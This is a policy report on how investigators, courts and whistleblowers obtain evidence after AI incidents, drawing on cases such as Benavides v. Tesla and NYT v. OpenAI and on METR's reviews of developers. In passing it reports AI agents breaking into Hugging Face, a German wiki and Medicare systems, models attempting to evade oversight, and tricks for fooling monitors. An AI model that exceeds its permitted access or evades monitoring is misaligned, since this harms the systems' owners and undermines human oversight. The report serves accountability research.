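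The blackout shows another weakness in SB 53, which covers "loss of control" that causes death. If the agent pursued an aim of its own, the developer would have to report the incident. But if the developer concluded that the power company's engineers had connected the agent to the wrong system, it might decide that nobody had lost control of the model. Whether the state learned of the deaths would then depend on the developer's own view of the cause, which an investigation is supposed to establish. A better rule would require a report whenever a powerful model is involved in such harm.

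### What public bodies did in 2026

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, sent OpenAI a letter asking for documents by October 1. MeriTalk reports that he relied on METR's findings but objected to the limits on the investigators' access and to OpenAI's redactions. His most serious accusation was that OpenAI had known of the rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. METR had not examined whether this was true, but on-call staff advised letting the run continue on June 27, which makes the accusation a reasonable starting point for a congressional inquiry.

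Developers can decline a request made by letter, as Ryan and Casar had already learned. A committee can issue a subpoena, but its majority usually controls that power. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey predicted the new chairs would issue a large number of subpoenas. It also reports that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. Without such a panel, several committees may ask the same companies for the same records.

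*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised investigations and new rules at a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2. Republicans and their witnesses argued that officials should first use existing laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, said the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He wanted Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act. His account of the causes is persuasive, but it also means an investigator needs staff messages and approvals as well as model logs.

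Under existing laws, investigators can get only some of those records. Johnson notes that the main US hacking statute requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of these cases no person had told the agent to break in. The statute is therefore a poor basis for a criminal investigation, which would otherwise allow investigators to seek search warrants. The FTC can demand documents, and an official there confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the FTC usually investigates whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, so it could expose a false safety claim without explaining why 700 agents joined an attack.

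Australian legislators got OpenAI's and Anthropic's executives to answer questions in public within two weeks of learning about the Medicare breach. The European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The two responses show a trade-off. A hearing is quick and public but depends heavily on what witnesses choose to say, while a regulator can demand more information but can also publish less of what it learns.

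### Bills for an AI accident board

The bill Markey introduced on September 24 comes closest to copying the NTSB. It would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. It would not assign fault or liability. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

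The board's remit centres on federal computer systems and critical infrastructure, so it would clearly cover a blackout. Hugging Face is a private platform, so the board might have had to treat that attack as a near miss or as a weakness in the AI supply chain. A hijacked hobbyists' wiki would be even harder to fit into the remit. The voluntary reporting system has the same limitation as the developers' own disclosures in 2026, because a company with something to hide can choose not to report.

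A bipartisan House bill of November 18, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes rules on conflicts of interest and access to information but mentions no subpoena power. The board would need a majority vote to open an inquiry and would apply published selection criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. CISA helps to protect federal networks, so the board might have to investigate its own parent agency after an attack on one. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid that kind of conflict. A July Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would similarly put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within an institute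 of the Commerce Department, and the heads of government bodies would choose its members.

Other bills would require developers to report incidents that a board could then investigate. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that the act would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. This requirement would have added little in July, when OpenAI announced its role within a day of making the connection. It might have helped much more in late May, when agents had already reached the internet, by giving officials six weeks' warning.

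According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act combines incident reports with independent audits and emergency powers, and would override some state laws. The override could do harm if the federal system is weaker than the state laws it replaces. If the bill does not pass by early January, it will lapse with the old Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Expertise, secrecy and political control

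A public investigator would compete for staff with companies that can pay far more. RAND's findings suggest that an agency that loses this competition ends up depending on the people it is investigating. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on Mythos 5 are the best evidence that a government can hire people with the necessary expertise. But the institute lacked legal power and depended on an agreement with Anthropic. Most of the US bodies that opened inquiries in 2026 had legal power but lacked the institute's expertise.

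Representative Eric Burlison raised a related worry at the December hearing, that a rule that takes two or three years to write may be obsolete when it takes effect. This is a good objection to detailed technical standards, but a much weaker one to a power to demand records, which should remain useful however the models change.

Aviation offers a compromise on leaks. Federal law forbids the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, but the agency releases a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise publish excerpts of a model's reasoning and withhold working attacks and victims' passwords. The NTSB also punishes parties that leak. In June 2024 it cut Boeing off from information in the inquiry into a door panel that had blown out of a 737, after the company discussed non-public details with reporters. An AI board would find that sanction harder to use, because the developer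 might be the only party that understood the model. No sanction would recover stolen weights, which is the best argument for leaving them on the developer's premises.

Political interference is harder to prevent through institutional design. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major hacks. Some of its members worked full-time in the private sector. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security wanted the board to have subpoena power, but Congress had not granted it. Even without that power, the board got Microsoft to correct a public statement during its review of a Chinese intrusion at the company, published in 2024. The statement had given a likely cause for the theft of a signing key, and Microsoft corrected it only after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

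In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return. A board created by statute, such as the NTSB, is more secure, but in May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

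An administration has more reasons to interfere in an AI investigation than in most plane crash investigations. The government buys the models, wants US companies to stay ahead of China and has already used its discretion over individual developers. In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan complained that Washington was deciding "company by company" who could have a new model, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An official with the power to demand evidence could use it selectively, to protect some companies. Fixed terms for board members and a limit on how many come from one party help. A public docket also helps, because others could find inconvenient facts in it that the board ignored.

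### When the harm is in another country

Services Australia could examine its own server but had no direct claim to the transcripts in California that would explain the agent's conduct. Australia's parliament could question OpenAI's executives when they appeared, but a legislature has little power over people and records abroad. Police can request evidence through mutual legal assistance treaties, but these requests are slow and generally require a suspected crime, which may be lacking if nobody intended the break-in.

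The EU has more influence because its Act applies to developers anywhere that sell their models in Europe, and it can fine them based on their worldwide turnover. A small country could pass the same law, but a developer might leave the market rather than hand over its weights. If the developer never sold anything there, or if its own government forbade it to cooperate, fines would not make it comply.

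Aviation deals with this by treaty. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can each send a representative with advisers. Those countries also supply information from their manufacturers. Under a similar treaty for AI, Australia could have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach while a US board with the power to demand evidence collected OpenAI's transcripts for it. Until Congress creates such a board, investigators in other countries will usually have to ask the developer for evidence, because most of the companies in this report's cases are American.

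## Evidence obtained through courts and employees

Victims of an AI catastrophe can obtain some of the developer's evidence without waiting for Congress to create an investigator. If they sue, a court can order the developer to hand over records. Employees are another source the developer does not fully control, because some of them already know what the records contain.

### How a lawsuit reaches private records

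Suppose the family of someone who died in the invented blackout sues both the developer and the power company in a US federal court. Both companies should have started saving evidence before the suit, because the duty to preserve begins when a company reasonably should know that evidence may be relevant to litigation it can anticipate. EDRM's *Sanctions Denied Because of Lack of Prejudice* describes a 2025 ruling in which a passenger's injury on a transit agency's wheelchair lift was enough to start the duty. Deaths in a blackout would presumably do the same for the power company. The developer's duty might begin later, when it learns that its model was running the agent.

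In discovery, the next stage, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. The family may ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. That could include the transcripts, the internal evaluations, staff messages about the agent's permissions, and records of the company's dealings with outside investigators. For example, a plaintiff suing over the Hugging Face attack might obtain OpenAI's comments on METR's drafts.

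Most of this material stays out of public view. Judges issue protective orders, which let each side's lawyers and experts study trade secrets and private data but forbid them to use what they learn outside the case. An expert might examine a model's weights under such an order, find a dangerous flaw, and be unable to warn the model's other customers. Documents usually become public only when a party files them openly or shows them at trial, and most suits settle before then.

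### When a company loses electronic records

If the developer had deleted the transcripts, the judge would apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in December 2015. The judge would first ask whether the developer should have preserved them, whether it lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and whether the family could get the same information elsewhere. If the power company had kept a full copy, the rule would provide no remedy.

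Under the rule reproduced in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, if the information is permanently lost and the loss harms the family's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as making the developer pay costs or letting the family tell the jury about the deletion. Harsher measures require a finding that the developer intended to deprive the family of the information. The judge may then presume that the records were unfavourable to the developer, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or enter a default judgment against the developer without a trial. In *Mkrtchyan v. Sacramento County*, a federal court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, suggested that intent need only be shown to be more likely than not.

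An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness could justify one. At least four had held that it could, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The committee that rewrote Rule 37(e) required intent because someone who destroys a record to keep it out of court probably expects it to hurt their case, while a careless company may just as easily have lost something that would have helped it. The committee also worried that companies were saving far too much, at great expense, because they feared being punished for a mistake.

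The intent requirement protects companies even when they fail badly to preserve evidence. In *Borum v. Brentwood Village, LLC* (2019), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an employee of one of the plaintiffs had deleted relevant records after the suit began. The judge found no intent to deprive the defendants of them and awarded only some fees and costs. The 2015 change also did not alter the law on physical evidence, so some federal courts could punish carelessly scrapping a circuit breaker more severely than carelessly deleting the transcript that shows why it opened.

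For AI incidents, the rule has two weaknesses. The company that deleted the records usually holds the evidence of its intent, and the rule does not require anyone to create records or to keep them before litigation is foreseeable. A developer can therefore delete all transcripts after 30 days, or agree with a customer to store none, without violating the rule. The family's lawyers would have to show that before the thirtieth day the developer knew enough about the blackout to be required to stop the automatic deletion.

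### Incident reports written for lawyers

Companies often have lawyers direct the inquiry into a serious incident, partly because US courts generally exempt from discovery documents prepared because of expected litigation. This doctrine is called work-product protection. Capital One, an American bank, tried to use this protection after a data breach in 2019.

The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to help with such incidents. It confirmed the breach in July, hired a law firm, and four days later signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work but report to the lawyers. When customers sued, they asked for Mandiant's report.

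In June 2020 a federal judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it could not. Mandiant's agreements from before and after the breach covered virtually identical services. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the findings for ordinary business. The customers' side received the report under a protective order, so the ruling did not make it public.

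A company can plan around this decision. Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage firms from keeping an incident-response company on call, and the judge replied that they could still protect a report by using a different vendor, team or scope of work. He also mentioned an earlier case in which the retailer Target had run two investigations of a breach and kept the lawyers' version private. OpenAI's arrangement with CrowdStrike falls between these cases because it combines checking findings for a public report, which looks like ordinary business, with assisting outside lawyers, which does not. A court would need to see the contracts to decide which documents plaintiffs could obtain. The protection covers documents written for the lawsuit, but not server logs and transcripts that existed anyway.

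### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The best evidence of what Autopilot had detected was a "snapshot", a package of video and sensor data that the car compiled and sent to Tesla.

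Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded its data immediately after the crash and Tesla's system confirmed receiving it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Two months later a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

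Benavides Leon's sister sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced forward-facing video and some logs, but said it had searched its servers by the car's identification numbers and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla's answer remained the same after two hearings in 2024.

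In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what data it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the machine could trigger software updates that overwrite deleted files. That October he examined a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the snapshot and a record that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data on its servers all along.

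How Tesla missed the data remains disputed. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the central copy. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) quotes him as adding that this person was most likely deleting a large batch of files and had not singled out the crash. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data throughout. Perhaps some pieces survived the deletion, since Tesla's system unpacks each snapshot and spreads the files across several servers.

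The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had deliberately concealed the data and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. She considered the request under Rule 37(b), which deals with disobeying discovery orders. Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic data, would have been a poor fit because the plaintiffs had recovered the data. Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but made it repay the cost of the recovery.

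Both sides used the recovered video at trial. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him. Jurors also heard how Tesla had handled the data. On August 1, 2025, they assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), they awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

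A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, Tesla's handling of the evidence counted against it with the jury, even though the judge had not found that Tesla acted with intent. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant and argued that letting the jury hear about it was one ground for a new trial. In February 2026, Bloom refused to set aside the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

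Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states urged the court in July to reverse the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had a second copy of the evidence in a store room. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the police have no such copy. Even in car cases, future plaintiffs may be unable to recover this evidence, because greentheonly says Tesla has tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

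Discovery can also clear a company of an allegation. In a lawsuit over another Autopilot crash, near Houston, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that Tesla had probably deleted data. According to a correction to Kushner's article, the lawyers later learned through discovery that Tesla had not deleted it.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and a court later merged its case with similar ones. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT conversation logs to see whether the chatbot reproduced their articles. According to Reuters' *OpenAI loses fight to keep ChatGPT logs secret in copyright case* (2025), they also wanted to rebut OpenAI's claim that they had "hacked" the chatbot to manufacture evidence.

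The plaintiffs first had to stop OpenAI from deleting its chat logs. In May 2025, over OpenAI's objections, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve them. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that the order covered chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI said it was being forced to abandon its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein replied that its user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. The obligation to save new conversations ended that September, although OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

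OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with agreements to store nothing. A court can stop a developer from deleting the conversations of a huge number of users at once, but only if the developer stored those conversations.

The parties then argued over how much of the surviving data the newspapers could see. They settled on a sample of 20 million conversations from tens of billions, with identifying details removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the newspapers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) explains that the other conversations could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026.

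METR faced the same problem at OpenAI, whose early searches missed most of the relevant transcripts. The newspapers could search the full sample themselves.

OpenAI's privacy objection deserves weight, because the people whose conversations it had to produce were not parties to the case. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) cites a law-review article on the failure of anonymisation. Someone who tells a chatbot about a rare illness and a small employer may be recognisable without a name. Wang thought the reduction in volume, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough, but these safeguards lower the privacy risk without eliminating it.

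Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports a different reply from Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who says that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected all this data. He has a point about ordinary chats. But for an agent that controls breakers, early deletion would protect users' privacy but destroy the best record of an accident. Internal test transcripts raise fewer privacy problems for a court because they may contain few customers' secrets, though the developer would then object that they reveal how it trains its models.

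### Speed, reach and publicity

The table shows how long plaintiffs in these cases waited for the evidence and who could see it.

| Case | Time to evidence | What the plaintiffs obtained | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | About 11 months from the confirmed breach to the judge's order | The consultant's report | The plaintiffs' side, under a protective order |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Five and a half years from the crash to the recovery | Video and sensor data | The public, at trial nine months later |
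| New York Times v. OpenAI | About two years from the first suit to Stein's ruling | 20 million de-identified conversations | The plaintiffs' side, under a protective order |

A developer would have changed its models many times in any of these periods, so discovery is much more useful for assigning responsibility than for preventing a second accident. The preservation order is the exception, because a judge can issue one within days and leave arguments about access for later.

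Courts can obtain a wider range of evidence. They can require executives and engineers to testify under oath, and they can order OpenAI to produce the staff messages that its agreement with METR left out. But they act only when someone with a legal claim can afford to sue, and the owner of a dormant German wiki may have too little to gain from suing. A judge will also limit discovery to the dispute, so a suit over one break-in might never uncover a pattern across hundreds of training runs.

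How much the public learns can depend on whether plaintiffs settle. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla had settled at least four other cases before trial. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon say they turned down a confidential settlement worth "a lot of money" because they wanted people to know what Tesla had done. If they had accepted, the testimony about the snapshot might have stayed private. Even in this case, Bloom issued the ruling on the missing data under seal.

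### What the law protects when employees speak

Employees can raise an alarm years before a court orders disclosure, if the law makes it safe enough. California's SB 53 gives two levels of protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. All employees may report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including a developer's materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failure to report a critical incident. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents may also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law.

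SB 53 protects the smaller group only when the danger is catastrophic, which it defines as dozens of casualties or enormous damage. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the ExploitGym run, so an engineer who disagreed with the June 27 advice to let it continue would have needed to belong to this group and have reasonable cause to foresee harm on that scale for SB 53 to protect them. An engineer worried about break-ins at a few companies might have had no protection under the law.

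The law also doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, though an earlier version included contractors. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat because the employee can win damages and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, find the text inadequate but think the state could make up for this by interpreting it generously.

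EU law covers more people. A 2019 directive protects people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work, and the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the directive also covers family members, which would matter around San Francisco, where both spouses often work in AI. The directive protects disclosure to the press in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. An engineer employed in California might still find it hard to enforce these rights.

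The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, without setting a minimum number of deaths, and companies could not make them sign the protection away.

### What confidentiality agreements still deter

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. SB 53 now forbids contracts and policies that stop employees making the disclosures it protects, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. A 2016 federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence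 to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

Neither law gives an employee a general right to speak to journalists, to METR or to the company whose servers an agent attacked. A confidentiality agreement can therefore deter the disclosures that would have helped most in 2026, such as an early call to Hugging Face or to the owner of the German wiki. It also discourages employees who are unsure whether a concern meets the legal test, since a mistake could cost them legal fees and their job.

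### What an insider can prove without documents

Insiders who speak often have only their memories to offer. The four people who told Reuters about a dispute inside OpenAI could describe what colleagues had said, but outsiders have no messages to check against the company's denial. An employee who attended a meeting is a good witness to what people said there, but a much weaker one to why an agent opened a breaker, because explaining that requires logs and transcripts that few staff will have read in full.

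Sworn testimony can also be wrong. The Tesla technician declared under penalty of perjury that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer. Tesla later withdrew that account because other evidence contradicted it, and the technician testified that he had not read the declaration carefully enough.

An insider who copies documents would be more persuasive, but could be accused of theft and could spread a dangerous model's secrets. Insiders can often achieve nearly as much by telling an official or a plaintiff's lawyer a document's title, its date and the system that stores it. The developer would then find it hard to claim that it searched for the document and couldn't find it.

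## The case for publishing the evidence, and the case for secrecy

Subpoenas, lawsuits and invitations mostly open a developer's records to a few more people, such as METR's three researchers at OpenAI or experts working under a judge's protective order. The public then receives their conclusions. Supporters of publication want developers to release the evidence itself, so that people outside the inquiry can check whether the conclusions follow from it.

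### Why readers need more than the findings

The argument for access began with auditors. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors miss too much if they can only query a model and read its answers. Auditors who have the weights can mount stronger attacks on the model and study its internals, and they can design better-targeted tests if they also have the developer's documents and internal test results. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out that evaluators, like developers, have information to protect, since their private test questions lose their value if the developer sees them.

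These papers are about what an auditor needs to see. Someone who reads a redacted report on an unreleased model has less than black-box access, because they can't query the model.

When evidence is published, other readers can catch mistakes like those METR and Anthropic made early in their 2026 inquiries. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published timelines of the July attack, so anyone can see that the timelines differ by several hours on when the agents took control of the outside server. If either company had published only the date, outsiders would not know about the discrepancy.

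METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that judging a developer's evidence can depend on details the public lacks. METR concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had the list of questions from a non-public supplement. Readers without the supplement would have found it much harder to judge the survey's wording.

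A few trusted reviewers can also all make the same mistake, because they work from data that the same developer chose and talk to the same staff. They may also hope to be invited back, a pressure that METR acknowledged after the OpenAI investigation. Publishing the evidence lets people who want nothing from the developer examine it.

Developers rarely have a commercial reason to be so open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, gave IBM 95 but xAI and Midjourney only 14 each. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that major companies try to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The index covers ordinary disclosure, and a company has even less incentive to publish evidence that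 it caused harm.

Publishing the evidence would help less than supporters sometimes suggest. Few people could carefully read OpenAI's 1.2 million message-board entries, and without cryptographic checks they could not tell whether the set was complete. A duty to publish might also discourage developers from looking for problems. METR has acknowledged this risk, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary of METR's proposals.

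### What each reason for secrecy covers

Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold weights, training code and the recipe for a training dataset, because a competitor could use them directly. A list of the servers an agent entered, or a message in which someone dismissed an alert, may embarrass a company but would not help anyone build a competing product, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold such records.

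The model's reasoning is a harder case, since a rival could train its own model on a large quantity of it. OpenAI does not treat every line of reasoning as secret, since it let METR print thirty excerpts, but the amount released may matter more. Lucas Sato of METR listed "some longer reasoning trace extracts" among the material missing from METR's public evaluation of GPT-5. A short passage can show why an agent attacked a server and still be almost useless for training.

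Publishing attack methods can harm people who had no part in the incident, so investigators should keep working exploit code, stolen passwords and unrepaired flaws private. Most of this secrecy should be temporary. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, the details help other defenders and are of little use to an attacker. Hugging Face published lines of code less than two weeks after it first disclosed the intrusion. Tricks for fooling a monitor may need to stay secret longer, because text published online can end up in the training data of later models. These reasons for secrecy don't justify hiding how many agents took part or what warnings the developer's staff received.

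Privacy is a reason to keep users' conversations secret, and removing names doesn't always protect the people in them. It applies to much less of the record of an internal test with invented targets, although even there an agent may collect real people's data. Claude Opus 4.7 did so when it downloaded records from a company it had attacked by mistake. An investigator can delete those records and still publish the commands that fetched them. In the blackout, the power company could remove its engineers' names from the maintenance tickets and leave in the instructions that the agent read.

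Victims may ask a developer for silence because a full account would reveal their network layout or alarm their customers. A victim can reasonably ask for secrecy about its name, systems and data, but not about the developer's training methods or staff decisions. When a developer doesn't name the victims, outsiders cannot check what the victims asked for, so an investigator should be able to ask them directly. Some victims want more disclosure than the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July.

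Developers also argue that publication could help their rivals move faster. If evidence shows how to improve models more quickly, releasing it could leave everyone with less time to make those models safe. Such evidence will often be a trade secret too, but this harm would fall on the public, so the argument is harder to dismiss as self-interest. It applies to training techniques and whatever makes research more productive, but to very little of the evidence about an incident. For example, knowing when an agent opened a breaker doesn't help anyone build a better model. The risk of helping rivals is also not a reason to stop officials who build no models from reading the evidence in confidence.

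### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. The assessment was unrelated to any incident, but METR met the same argument there. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the work of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

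METR had much deeper access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. It covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's report at length in his newsletter thezvi. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and helped to collect and analyse the data. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

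METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, adds that most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but that considerable disagreement remained among the staff.

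The most precise published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

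METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Further automation could make the estimate too low.

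METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR had seen. The table compares some of the material METR examined with what became public.

| Question | What METR could examine | What the public version included |
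|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers | The growth estimates, and some unreleased models under codenames |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Surveys by team, interviews, counts of code, spending on AI agents | METR's guess of about 80%, and results from informal staff polls |
| What might slow progress down? | Efficiency records, computing power by area, forecasts for a future model | The conclusion that METR had seen no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, with analysis of the bottlenecks removed |

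Some of the evidence left unredacted was weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

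METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Its report included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to uncutnews.ch, METR states that this table and other notes cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it could not describe some of them clearly without revealing the secret information. METR could not repeat the assurance about redactions that it had given after the OpenAI investigation, and wrote instead that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

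Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Even specialists with full access were this uncertain, so other researchers might well have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions prevented them from trying. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the general rate of progress had not changed. The unreleased models undermine that argument, but no outsider can test them.

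### Sam McCandlish's defence and the replies

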